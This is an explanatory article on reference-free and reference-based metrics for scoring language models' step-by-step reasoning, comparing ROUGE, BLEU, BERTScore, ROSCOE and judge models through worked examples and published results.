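# Scoring Step-by-Step Reasoning Without a Reference Solution

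## What is scored: steps, kinds of error, and the measure of a good metric

Language models usually write out their reasoning as a series of steps before they answer a question. People who build or study these models often want to know whether the steps are sound, for example to compare two models, pick the best of several attempts, or reward good steps during training. Reading every step by hand is slow, so since 2022 researchers have built automatic metrics that score each step or the whole series. The older metrics compare sentences for similarity of meaning or check them for contradictions. Newer approaches prompt a second language model to judge the steps, or train a model only to score them. Most of these methods do not need a human-written solution, because most problems do not have one.

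### Right answers from faulty steps

The usual measure of reasoning is answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the final answer matches the known one. It is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute. But in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) judge it insufficient, because a correct answer does not imply correct reasoning. Two mistakes can cancel out, or a model can guess or remember an answer and write a plausible argument for it.

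Solutions often reach a correct final answer despite a faulty step, and more often on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by open-source models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench (olympiad level) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (also olympiad level).

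Those solutions came from 2024 models, which are weak by current standards, but stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the correct answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a reasoning error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, call a correct answer with a flawed deduction a "false positive" and found such solutions across models, datasets and ways of generating text. Sampling more solutions from the same model did not alleviate the problem. False positives especially affected pass@N, a popular measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts ends in the right answer.

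A solution can also lack a proper derivation without containing a false statement. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model estimated the size of the primes, then tested nearby numbers until a product matched. Ren and colleagues call this "solution hacking", which means using search, enumeration or a guess in place of the step the problem was meant to test. Of the answers credited as correct, they classed between 8.2% and 44.1% as hacked, depending on the model. Their automatic detector found only about 61% of the hacks that human experts had confirmed, so they treat these figures as lower bounds. Whether a successful search counts as a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, since it is a fine method for someone who just wants the six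 primes.

### Source, chain, step and reference

The *source* is the problem statement and any text that comes with it. A *reasoning chain* is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. A *step* is the unit of the chain that receives a score, often a single sentence. A *reference solution* is a human-written chain that evaluators take as correct.

A *reference-based* metric compares the chain with a reference solution, while a *reference-free* metric uses only the source and the chain. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *ROSCOE*, one of the earliest suites of metrics for step-by-step reasoning. The distinction depends on a metric's input, not its formula. ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, normally needs a reference, but they also ran it reference-free by comparing the chain with the source.

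The meaning of "reference-free" varies, so anyone reading a published score should check which reference the evaluators did without. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses the term to mean that the method needs no gold answer, which is a stronger property than needing no worked solution. Some step scorers need no worked solution but do require the correct final answer, at least for training.

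Reference solutions can also contain errors. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) took 386 human-written derivations for logic problems, had a language model translate each step into formal logic, and used a solver to check whether the step followed from the premises its writer cited. Only 202 derivations (52.3%) passed every check. Of 230 steps that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow once the solver could use all the premises of the problem, so the writer had merely cited too few. Ansari and Liza read the other 39 by hand and found 21 real errors of human reasoning, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset's annotations. A disagreement between a chain and its reference is therefore only weak evidence that the chain is wrong until someone has checked both.

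The following constructed example is small enough to check by eye.

- Problem: Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8; how many are left?
- Reference: "Ann has 3 * 12 = 36 pens. She gives away 8, so 36 - 8 = 28 pens are left."
- Chain A: "Two full boxes hold 24 pens. The third box holds 12 and loses 8, leaving 4. 24 plus 4 is 28."
- Chain B: "Ann has 3 * 12 = 36 pens. She gives away 8, so 36 + 8 = 44 pens are left."

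Chain A is valid, although it uses a different method from the reference and never mentions the number 36. A difference in method is not an error, and Ren and colleagues make the same allowance when they define hacking. Chain B copies the reference almost word for word but is wrong. Answer accuracy happens to judge both chains correctly, but it would also give full credit to "Ann has 3 * 12 = 38 pens. She gives away 8, so 38 - 8 = 28 pens are left", where two miscalculations cancel.

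### Four criteria for a step

Calling a step "good" can mean several things. Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed the criteria in earlier work and sorted them into four.

*Groundedness* is agreement with the source. A step about Ann's pens is grounded if it uses the numbers and events of the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier treat groundedness as a narrower form of their first criterion, factuality, which also covers facts not in the source, such as the number of inches in a foot.

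*Validity* means that a step follows from what came before and contains no error. In work on factual and commonsense questions, researchers usually treat this as entailment, meaning that the earlier steps must imply the new one or at least not contradict it. In mathematics, they more often mean correctness, such as an accurate calculation.

*Coherence* requires that the chain has already stated everything a step relies on. Lee and Hockenmaier's example of an incoherent step is one that adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from.

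*Utility* is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Narrowly defined, a step has utility if it belongs to a correct solution. More broadly, its utility is an expected reward, estimated by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. Estimating it this way requires the correct answer but no reference solution.

A step can meet one criterion and fail another. If a chain begins "Ann buys 4 boxes of 12 pens" and continues "so she has 48 pens", the second step is valid because it follows from the first, but it disagrees with the source, which gives 3 boxes. The last step of chain B takes the 8 from the source and the 36 from the step before, so its inputs are grounded and it is coherent, but its conclusion does not follow. If the two sentences of the reference are reversed, "36 - 8 = 28 pens are left" is still correct subtraction,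 but the step is incoherent because nothing has yet explained the 36. "One box holds more pens than Ann gives away" is grounded, valid and coherent, but it does not help reach the answer. "The answer is probably 28" has utility on the broader reading, since a model that continues from it is likely to finish with 28, but nothing supports it.

Some metrics confuse validity with utility. According to *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), standard process reward models, which are trained to score every step, often give high scores to steps that are valid but unnecessary. A high score from such a model is therefore evidence that a step is valid, but little evidence that it is useful.

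It is less clear how much scores on the four criteria differ in practice. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate chains from 1 to 5 on four dimensions that follow Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme, with "faithfulness" (internal consistency without hidden shortcuts) in place of validity. Faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, while factuality's correlations with them were only 0.35 to 0.61. Chains that are good in one respect may tend to be good in the others, or the judge may have based all three ratings on one general impression. Correlations alone cannot separate these explanations. Lee and Hockenmaier found a similar pattern when they compared published results for many evaluators. Evaluators that were better at judging validity also tended to be better at judging coherence, but the link with judging groundedness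 was weak. They add that two highly correlated criteria are still distinct because their definitions differ.

Coherence is also the criterion human judges are most likely to disagree on, because every writer leaves out some obvious steps. Lee and Hockenmaier point to the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which is marked as a necessary step in one annotated dataset and as unnecessary in another.

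### Nine kinds of error

The criteria describe what a good step should do, but an evaluator who labels chains by hand needs a concrete list of the ways steps go wrong. Golovneva and colleagues read explanations that GPT-3 and other models had written and identified nine types of error. The examples in the table are constructed from the pens problem.

| Error type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
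| Grammar | Faulty or unnatural wording | "Ann have 36 pen." |
| Factuality | A detail does not match the source | "Ann buys 4 boxes." |
| Hallucination | Material absent from the source, and irrelevant or wrong | "Her brother takes 5 pens." |
| Redundancy | True, but not needed for the answer | "One box holds more pens than she gives away." |
| Repetition | Restates an earlier step | "So the number of Ann's pens is 36", after a step that gave 36 |
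| Missing step | The chain lacks something that the answer requires | "3 * 12 = 36, so 36 pens are left." |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not hang together | "She gives away 8. She keeps every pen." |
| Commonsense | Lacks a relation known from general knowledge | "She gives away 8, so 36 + 8 = 44." |
| Arithmetic | A miscalculation | "3 * 12 = 38" |

Chain B's mistake is a commonsense error. The sum 36 + 8 = 44 is correct as arithmetic, but the chain adds when someone gives pens away. Golovneva and colleagues illustrate this type of error with a chain about a couple who share diaper changes, in which the model adds the wife's share to the husband's when it should have subtracted.

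The error types correspond only loosely to the four criteria. Factuality and hallucination errors are failures of groundedness, and redundancy and repetition are failures of utility. Commonsense and arithmetic errors mostly concern validity. A missing step often leaves a later one without support, which is a failure of coherence. Despite its name, the *coherency* type covers contradictions between steps, which Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme places under validity. Grammar errors have no counterpart in that scheme.

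Later lists are shorter. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories for errors in 3,595 chains on science and logic problems: wrong outside knowledge, contradiction of the given facts, miscalculation, faulty logic, and other errors. Faulty logic accounts for 65.1% of errors overall, but the mix depends heavily on the subject. Miscalculation makes up 46.5% of errors in chemistry and none in four of the five kinds of logic problem. A metric that is good at catching one type of error may therefore perform very well on one dataset and very poorly on another.

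Annotators also need a rule for labeling the steps after the first mistake, which a list of error types doesn't provide. Suppose a chain contains "3 * 12 = 38" and then "38 - 8 = 30". The subtraction in the second step is correct, but the result is wrong because it starts from 38. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such later steps ambiguous, so they label only the earliest error. Golovneva and colleagues label every step, and they told their annotators to judge each step's arithmetic in isolation and ignore inherited errors. Under that rule, the second step has no arithmetic error. Two datasets can therefore label the same chain differently without either being wrong.

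### Embeddings and entailment models

Most of the older reference-free metrics rely on two tools. A *sentence embedding* is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths as vectors, or cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Golovneva and colleagues took an existing embedding model, SimCSE, and trained it further on reasoning problems to move each source closer to its correct solution and away from a corrupted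 version of that solution. They did this because ordinary embeddings mainly capture what a sentence is about, and "36 - 8 = 28 pens are left" is about much the same thing as "36 + 8 = 44 pens are left".

An *entailment model*, or NLI model (for natural language inference), is a classifier for pairs of texts. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "Ann has 36 pens and gives away 8" entails "Ann has 28 pens left", contradicts "Ann has 44 pens left" and is neutral towards "Ann's pens are blue". Most entailment models are cross-encoders, small networks that process both texts together, whereas an embedding model processes each text separately. Processing the pair together helps to detect a "not" or a changed number, but Lee and Hockenmaier note that limited language understanding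 and short inputs hold these models back on complex tasks. Their probabilities are also estimates learned from labelled pairs. Ansari and Liza explain that in logic, premises S entail a conclusion C only if C is true under every interpretation that makes all of S true. A solver can test this by searching for a case where S holds and C fails. An entailment model does not perform this search, so it may give a high probability of entailment to a step that only sounds as if it follows.

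### Two collections of known errors

Before trusting a metric, researchers need to test it. They can do this directly, on reasoning chains whose errors are already known, which is called *meta-evaluation*. They can also do it indirectly, by using the metric to select or train models and seeing whether the models' answers improve. Golovneva and colleagues assembled two collections of chains for meta-evaluation, one with errors they introduced and one with naturally occurring errors.

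For the first, they started from six datasets with gold reasoning chains: three of mathematics problems, and one each of science explanations, formal rule-following and commonsense questions. They left half of the chains unchanged and perturbed the other half, using a program to insert a known error by rule. Eight of the twelve rules apply to any text: repeat a step, remove one, shuffle all the steps, swap steps, negate a step, insert a random step from another chain, damage the grammar, or replace a named entity. The other four apply to mathematics and shuffle the numbers or the operations, or replace a single number or operation at random. Each chain's label records whether the program changed it, so labeling takes no extra work and the collection can be very large.

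Errors generated by rule differ somewhat from those a model would make. Replacing the minus sign in the pens reference with a plus produces "36 + 8 = 28", a false equation that a calculator could catch. In chain B, the model also adds instead of subtracting, but it computes the sum correctly as 44, so the equation is true.

The second collection contains 965 chains that models wrote for problems from five datasets: 210 from DROP (questions that require counting or sorting facts in a passage), 200 from GSM8K, 151 from e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), and 195 from CosmosQA and 209 from SemEval (both commonsense reading). GPT-3 wrote most of them. Five expert annotators rated each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherency, and answered yes-or-no questions about the nine error types. This took about two and a half minutes per chain. Golovneva and colleagues first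 tried anonymous crowd workers but struggled to get accurate labels from them, even at more than $30 an hour.

The two collections contain very different errors. Annotators found a required step missing in 396 of the 965 chains, by far the most common error. They found factuality errors in 165 chains and coherency errors in 159. Arithmetic errors and repetitions, which are easy to produce by rule, occur in only 10 chains each.

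### Somers' D

An evaluator needs one number for how well a metric's scores agree with the known labels of a set of chains. Golovneva and colleagues use *Somers' D*, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, take all possible pairs of one sound chain and one faulty chain, including ties, as the total. Somers' D is the fraction of these pairs in which the sound chain has the higher score, minus the fraction in which the faulty chain does.

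Suppose a metric gives three sound chains the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two faulty chains 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each sound chain with each faulty one gives six pairs. The sound chains at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both faulty ones, so those four pairs are in the right order. The sound chain at 0.6 scores higher than the faulty one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7. Five pairs are in the right order and one is not, so D = (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67. Random scoring would give a D near 0, and a metric that consistently scored faulty chains higher would have a negative D.

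Golovneva and colleagues give an equivalent formula, D(Y|X) = τ(X,Y)/τ(X,X), where X is the error label, Y is the score and τ is Kendall's rank correlation, a more familiar measure that counts pairs among all the chains. The five chains in the example form ten pairs, but four of these join chains with the same label and so have no right or wrong order. Kendall's τ is therefore 4/10 = 0.4, and even a perfect metric could reach only 6/10. Dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives 0.67 again. They preferred Somers' D because it removes the limit that repeated labels place on τ.

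For a yes-or-no label, D also equals twice the ROC area minus one. The ROC area, which many papers report as AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sound chain outscores a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half. Here it is 5/6, so D is 2 × 5/6 - 1 = 0.67. Readers can use this conversion to compare papers that report D with papers that report AUC. A D of 0.5 means the metric orders three in four such pairs correctly.

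Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. If every sound chain scored 0.51 and every faulty one 0.50, D would be a perfect 1. A cut-off between those values would separate the chains without error, but an evaluator cannot determine from D where the cut-off lies or whether it would work on another dataset.

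## Comparing a chain with a reference solution: when overlap finds errors and when it misses them

If someone has already written a correct solution, the easiest way to score a chain is to measure how closely its text matches that solution. Researchers borrowed the tools for this from machine translation and summarization, where they had long compared a program's output with human-written text. On grade-school mathematics problems, a plain text-overlap score agrees with human judgements of the reasoning better than any of ROSCOE's reference-free scores do. The usual objection to overlap scores, that they measure similar wording and miss logical errors, is easy to demonstrate on a single chain and holds for some kinds of dataset.

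### ROUGE and BLEU

Every text-overlap score starts by splitting both texts into *tokens*, which are usually words and numbers. The usual tokenizer for ROUGE lowercases the text and discards all characters except letters and digits. This removes the signs for multiplication, subtraction and equality from the reference for the pens problem, leaving 17 tokens: "ann has 3 12 36 pens she gives away 8 so 36 8 28 pens are left".

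ROUGE-1 counts the single tokens that two texts share. Suppose the chain has c tokens, the reference has r, and they have k in common, where a repeated token counts only as often as it occurs in both. Then:

- precision P = k/c
- recall R = k/r
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2k/(c + r)

Chain B, the faulty one, also has 17 tokens and differs from the reference only in having 44 where the reference has 28. So k = 16, and F1 = 32/34 = 16/17 = 0.94. Chain A, the valid one, has 21 tokens and shares only four with the reference ("pens", "12", "8" and "28"), so its F1 is 8/38 = 0.21, less than a quarter of Chain B's score.

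ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. ROUGE-L replaces k with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For chain B that length is still 16, so its score stays at 0.94. Chain A mentions pens before 12 and the reference mentions them after, so at most three of the four shared tokens are in the same order, and the score falls to 6/38 = 0.16.

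BLEU comes from machine translation. It combines the precision for runs of one, two, three and four tokens and adds a penalty for short texts:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the chain's n-token runs that also occur in the reference. BP is 1 if the chain is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 - r/c) if it is shorter. With the same tokens as before, chain B has precisions of 16/17, 14/16, 12/15 and 10/14, which gives a BLEU of 0.83. The one wrong number causes four of the 14 four-token runs to mismatch, so it lowers BLEU more than it lowers ROUGE-1. But chain A shares no two-token run with the reference, so its p₂ is 0, which makes its BLEU 0.

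### BERTScore and BARTScore

Chain A loses some of its marks because "loses 8" and "gives away 8" use different words for the same event. Two newer scores try to compare meanings instead. BERTScore gives every token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. It then pairs each token of the chain with the most similar token of the reference and averages the similarities:

P = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)

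where hᵢ and rⱼ are the embeddings of the chain's and the reference's tokens. Recall is the same average taken over the reference's tokens, and the final score is again the F1 of the two.

BARTScore uses BART, a network that generates text, to estimate how probable one text is given another. For a given text x and a scored text y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the score is Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x), where the weights wₜ are normally equal. The logarithms are negative, so a score closer to zero means a more probable text. An evaluator can use the reference solution as x and the chain as y, or the reverse.

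Both scores penalize paraphrase less than ROUGE does, but they still add up small contributions from every token, and most tokens in a faulty chain are correct.

### Why overlap puts the pens chains in the wrong order

Two separate things go wrong in the pens example. First, ROUGE gives every token the same weight, even though a whole solution can depend on one token. If a chain of c tokens differs from an equally long reference in a single number, its ROUGE-1 is (c - 1)/c, which gets closer to 1 as the solution gets longer. A tokenizer that kept the operators would hardly help, because chain B would then match the reference in 19 of 21 tokens and still score 0.90.

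The penalty also depends on where the mistake is. If a chain starts with "3 * 12 = 38" and carries the wrong number forward to "38 - 8 = 30", three tokens change and ROUGE-1 drops to 14/17 = 0.82. Chain B's mistake is in the last step, so no later number changes. An error therefore lowers ROUGE more when it changes more of the later numbers, which has little to do with how serious the error is.

The second problem is that most questions have many valid solutions, and the reference is only one of them. Chain A gets a low score because it counts full boxes first. Of two valid chains, the one that more closely resembles the reference writer's habits will score higher.

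How much this matters over a whole dataset depends on how much valid chains differ from one another. If a model writes much like the people who wrote the references, its valid chains will score high, and even a few wrong numbers will lower the score noticeably. The effect of an error will be hidden if valid chains vary a lot. An evaluator can't tell from one pair of invented chains which situation is more common, so the claim that overlap misses logical errors needs testing on real data. The appendix of *ROSCOE* has the most detailed results on this, though the most impressive of them are misleading.

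### Perfect scores on perturbed chains

Golovneva and colleagues used ROUGE to compare the chains in their six perturbed datasets with the reference solutions. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all reached a Somers' D of 1.000 on every dataset. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that word overlap detects reasoning errors perfectly.

The result is an artefact of how Golovneva and colleagues built the collection. Its sound chains are unchanged copies of the reference solutions, so each has a ROUGE score of 1, and almost any change produces a lower score. A program that only checked whether two texts were identical would do as well. They give this explanation for why some reference-based scores are perfect. No sound chain in the collection solves its problem differently from the reference, so the test cannot reveal the second problem from the pens example.

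The 1.000 also leaves out some complete failures, because it is the best result over all types of perturbation. When the program replaced one arithmetic operation at random or shuffled the operations, all three versions of ROUGE had a D of 0.000 on all three mathematics datasets. ROUGE-1 also had a D of 0.000 wherever the program shuffled or swapped steps, since reordering a text doesn't change which words it contains.

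The tokenizer is a better explanation for ROUGE's failure on operations than the one Golovneva and colleagues give. It discards the operators, so "36 - 8 = 28" and "36 + 8 = 28" become the same three tokens, the perturbed chain also scores 1, and every pair is a tie. BERTScore, which keeps the operators, had a D of at least 0.998 on these perturbations. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the failure to ROUGE scoring word sequences, which makes it weak at catching small changes within a step. But replacing one number is just as small a change, and ROUGE-L had a D of 1.000 for that on the same three datasets. An evaluator who wants to use ROUGE on mathematics should at least change the tokenizer, for example by replacing each operator with a word.

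### Model-written chains for grade-school mathematics

Model-written chains are a much better test, because a sound chain can differ from the reference. Golovneva and colleagues had human labels for such chains on five datasets, but only two, GSM8K and e-SNLI, included human-written explanations to use as references.

The table gives Somers' D for both. "Logic errors" are the coherency type, in which the annotators also included conclusions without enough support. Each ROSCOE entry is the best of its many scores in that setting, chosen using the labels, so the comparison favours ROSCOE.

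| Human judgement | Chains with the error | ROUGE-L, source only | ROUGE-L, with reference | Best ROSCOE, source only | Best ROSCOE, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: overall quality | (rated 1 to 5) | 0.176 | 0.591 | 0.322 | 0.806 |
| GSM8K: logic errors | 57 of 200 | 0.120 | 0.575 | 0.219 | 0.712 |
| GSM8K: missing step | 81 of 200 | 0.252 | 0.730 | 0.354 | 0.896 |
| GSM8K: arithmetic errors | 7 of 200 | 0.212 | 0.715 | 0.563 | 0.725 |
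| e-SNLI: overall quality | (rated 1 to 5) | 0.222 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.428 |
| e-SNLI: logic errors | 17 of 151 | -0.259 | -0.351 | 0.531 | 0.293 |
| e-SNLI: missing step | 40 of 151 | 0.557 | 0.628 | 0.599 | 0.679 |

On GSM8K, ROUGE-L with a reference does better than every reference-free ROSCOE score in all four rows. For logic errors, its D of 0.575 means that it correctly ranks about 79% of pairs containing one sound and one faulty chain, compared with about 61% for the best reference-free score. The arithmetic figure is less reliable because only seven chains contained an arithmetic error, while the figures for logic errors and missing steps are based on many more.

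The improvement comes from the reference. When ROUGE-L compared the chain only with the source, its D was 0.120 for logic errors and 0.212 for arithmetic errors, and neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

It makes sense that overlap works on problems like these, because they are short and a correct solution usually has to pass through the same intermediate numbers. A wrong step changes a number and often the numbers after it. The model's chains also closely resemble the references. In one pair that Golovneva and colleagues print, the man "chews 4 pieces of gum a day" in the reference and "eats 4 pieces of gum a day" in the model's version, and both solutions then multiply 4 by 30. The high figure for missing steps also makes sense, because omitting a step removes its words and numbers from the chain, which lowers recall.

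However, anyone who has the reference solution also has the correct answer and can easily check a chain's final answer against it. A chain with a logic error will often fail that check. Golovneva and colleagues do not include answer accuracy among the metrics they compare, and they do not report separate results for chains that reached the right answer. Their figures therefore do not show whether ROUGE-L detects faulty reasoning behind correct answers, where a step metric would be most useful, or mainly identifies chains with wrong answers.

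### ROSCOE's own scores with a reference

The highest figures for GSM8K come from ROSCOE's reference-based scores, which compare the chain and the reference step by step. They rest on an alignment value for each step. For a step hᵢ and another text with sentences t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

align(hᵢ, t) = (1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, tⱼ))/2

Each step's score is its similarity to the closest sentence in the reference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Reasoning Alignment* is the average of these scores over the chain's steps. *Redundancy* is the lowest score, so it drops if even one step resembles nothing in the reference. *Missing Step* is the lowest score when each reference step is instead compared with its closest match in the chain.

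The score that did best on overall quality, with a D of 0.806, goes by the name *Hallucination* and uses both the source and the reference:

Hallucination = 1 - maxᵢ [(1 - align(hᵢ, source)) × (1 - align(hᵢ, reference))]

Suppose the step that fits worst has an alignment of 0.7 with the source and 0.6 with the reference. The product is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the chain scores 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. A step that closely matches either text has a product near 0 and barely lowers the score. Because the formula keeps only the largest product, one badly fitting step determines the score of the whole chain, whereas in ROUGE the matching tokens dilute its effect. This may be part of why the formula does better than ROUGE.

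The score's name is a poor guide to what it detects. On GSM8K it had a D of 0.896 for missing steps but only 0.625 for hallucinations, of which there were eight. The choice of embeddings also matters. The 0.806 comes from the ordinary SimCSE model. With the version that Golovneva and colleagues trained further, the same score had a D of only 0.466 for quality. They speculate that training on whole chains may have made the model worse at representing individual words and sentences.

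### Why the result reverses on e-SNLI

On e-SNLI, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, ROUGE-L with a reference has a D of -0.351 for logic errors. This means that a chain with a logic error scores higher than a sound one in roughly two thirds of pairs. Filtering chains by this score would tend to keep the ones with logic errors.

In one example from the dataset, the first sentence describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the second claims that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The human-written reference is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A constructed chain, "Child does imply daughter and woman does imply mother", draws the opposite conclusion, but all nine of its tokens occur in the reference and its ROUGE-1 is 18/20 = 0.90. Another constructed chain, "The woman could be a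 babysitter, so she need not be the mother", is a sound argument but scores 6/24 = 0.25. A valid chain here has no intermediate numbers to reproduce, and leaving out a "not" can be enough to make a chain wrong.

This explains how overlap could be useless on e-SNLI, but not why the correlation is negative. For missing steps, ROUGE-L has a D of 0.628, so chains that leave something out correctly get low scores. The correlation is also negative for logic errors and positive for missing steps when ROUGE-L compares the chain only with the source, so the contents of the reference cannot be the main cause. ROUGE-L may be measuring how much of the situation a chain restates. A chain that says very little will often lack a required step but has few opportunities to draw a false conclusion, while one that repeats the details and then draws conclusions from them scores high and has more chances to go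 wrong.

This guess fits the numbers, but Golovneva and colleagues did not test it. Only 17 chains on e-SNLI had a logic error, so changing a few labels could change the size of the effect considerably. But the contrast with GSM8K is large enough to rule out any general claim that overlap detects logical errors or that it misses them. In the same study, with the same formula and annotators, D was 0.575 on one dataset and -0.351 on the other.

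The best score for logic errors on e-SNLI is ROSCOE's Self-Consistency, which needs no reference. It uses an entailment model to look for contradictions between steps. Its D was 0.531 on e-SNLI but only 0.219 on GSM8K.

### What ROSCOE's headline comparison leaves out

The main results of *ROSCOE*, read alone, give a different impression of overlap. The two tables that compare ROSCOE with older metrics score ROUGE, BERTScore, BARTScore and the other baselines against the source only, without a reference solution. In this setting, ROUGE-L's best D is between 0.106 and 0.365 on the six perturbed datasets, and ROSCOE's best scores are far higher on all six.

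This comparison is reasonable for someone who has no references, which is the situation ROSCOE is for. Golovneva and colleagues state this condition and note that the baselines were designed for comparison with a reference. But the comparison cannot support the broader claim that ROSCOE finds reasoning errors that measuring overlap with a reference would miss. On GSM8K, results in their own appendix contradict that claim for the reference-free scores.

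Comparing a chain with the source is also a different task, because it rewards copying. On DROP, where the source is a long passage, ROUGE-L had a D of -0.749 for redundancy when it compared chains only with the source. One redundant chain copies most of a passage about Peter the Great's campaign against Azov without getting closer to the answer. So when a paper reports that ROUGE or BERTScore performed badly on reasoning, the first thing to check is which text it compared the chains with.

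### Free-form answers and judges with a reference

Overlap can also fail when evaluators supply a reference. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, tested several metrics on statistics problems. They collected answers to 50 questions from five versions of small language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Human judges rated each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, and the researchers weighted the three ratings 40%, 35% and 25% to combine them. They computed Kendall's τ between these ratings and each automatic score.

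BLEU had a τ of 0.098 and BERTScore 0.022, so neither ranked the answers much better than chance. For the quality of the explanation alone, BERTScore's τ was -0.006. The alternative was to give a language model the question and the reference solution and have it grade the answer with the same rubric as the humans. Three judge models reached τ values of 0.298, 0.482 and 0.536.

All three judges received the reference, so the study compares two ways of using a reference and provides no evidence about judging without one. The judges were also among the models whose answers they graded.

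The references in this study look quite different from those in GSM8K, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the two results. The reference for a question about the thickness of cable sheaths consists partly of instructions, such as to explain why the hypotheses matter for product quality. A good answer would follow that instruction without repeating it. Overlap can fail even on a short calculation. For a question about drawing balls from an urn, the reference ends in 0.375 and a model's correct solution ends in 3/8, which is the same number but has no tokens in common with it.

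A judge model can recognize that 3/8 and 0.375 are equal, but having a reference does not make it reliable. On a gambling problem, one of the judges gave 3.5 out of 5 to a solution whose final answer was 0.0519, even though the reference in its prompt had the correct answer, 0.25.

### Several references for one problem

When a problem has many valid solutions, the most direct remedy is to use more than one reference. For *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced far more references than people could write. Their benchmark has 1,379 problems about applying legal and financial rules, such as which of two conflicting travel policies governs an expense claim. They wrote the rules in the formal language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, and used it to verify the answers. An algorithm then listed every derivation of the correct answer that has no unnecessary parts, by their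 definition of unnecessary, with an average of 192 per problem.

A chain's final score is the highest it gets against any of the reference solutions for its problem. A chain that follows an unusual but valid route should then match a reference that takes the same route. Because each comparison is with one complete derivation, a chain cannot get credit for matching pieces of several.

In the pens problem, adding a second reference written like chain A would raise chain A's ROUGE-1 from 0.21 to 1. Chain B would still score 0.94, because each chain keeps its highest score across the references, and adding a reference can't lower that. Extra references fix the low scores of chains that use a different method, but they don't help catch errors that change only a few words.

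The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested 16 model configurations, whose answer accuracy ranged from 45% to 66%, but the average BERTScore of their chains ranged only from 0.733 to 0.748. Scores on a version of ROSCOE's Reasoning Alignment had a similarly narrow range, from 0.595 to 0.619. The most accurate model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tied for the lowest alignment score, while GPT-5.4-Mini had the highest alignment score and the second-lowest accuracy. A good step metric need not rank models in order of accuracy, because accuracy doesn't measure whether the steps are sound. But a metric that gives 16 models nearly the same score is of little use for choosing between them.

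### Matching individual steps with a judge model

Wu and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-6-Luna, match the steps of five models' chains to reference solutions on 500 of the problems. They first selected up to three references that most resembled each chain. The judge then labeled every step of the chain as matched, valid but non-reference, incorrect, or unsupported, and recorded which reference steps the chain had established correctly.

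From these labels they computed scores much like ROUGE's, but with steps in place of tokens. If M of the chain's G steps are matched, and the chain covers C of the reference's R steps, then precision is M/G, coverage is C/R, and "derivation F1" is the harmonic mean of the two. They also measured *critical-step correctness*, the share of critical steps that the chain gets right. A step is critical if it occurs in every reference for the problem.

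Derivation F1 and critical-step correctness separate the five models much better than BERTScore does. BERTScore ranged from 75.5% to 76.1%, while derivation F1 ranged from 22.6% to 27.8% and critical-step correctness from 17.7% to 27.4%. MiniMax-M3 in thinking mode and Gemini-3.1-Flash answered nearly the same share of problems correctly (69% and 67%), but MiniMax-M3 got 27.4% of the critical steps right and Gemini-3.1-Flash only 17.7%.

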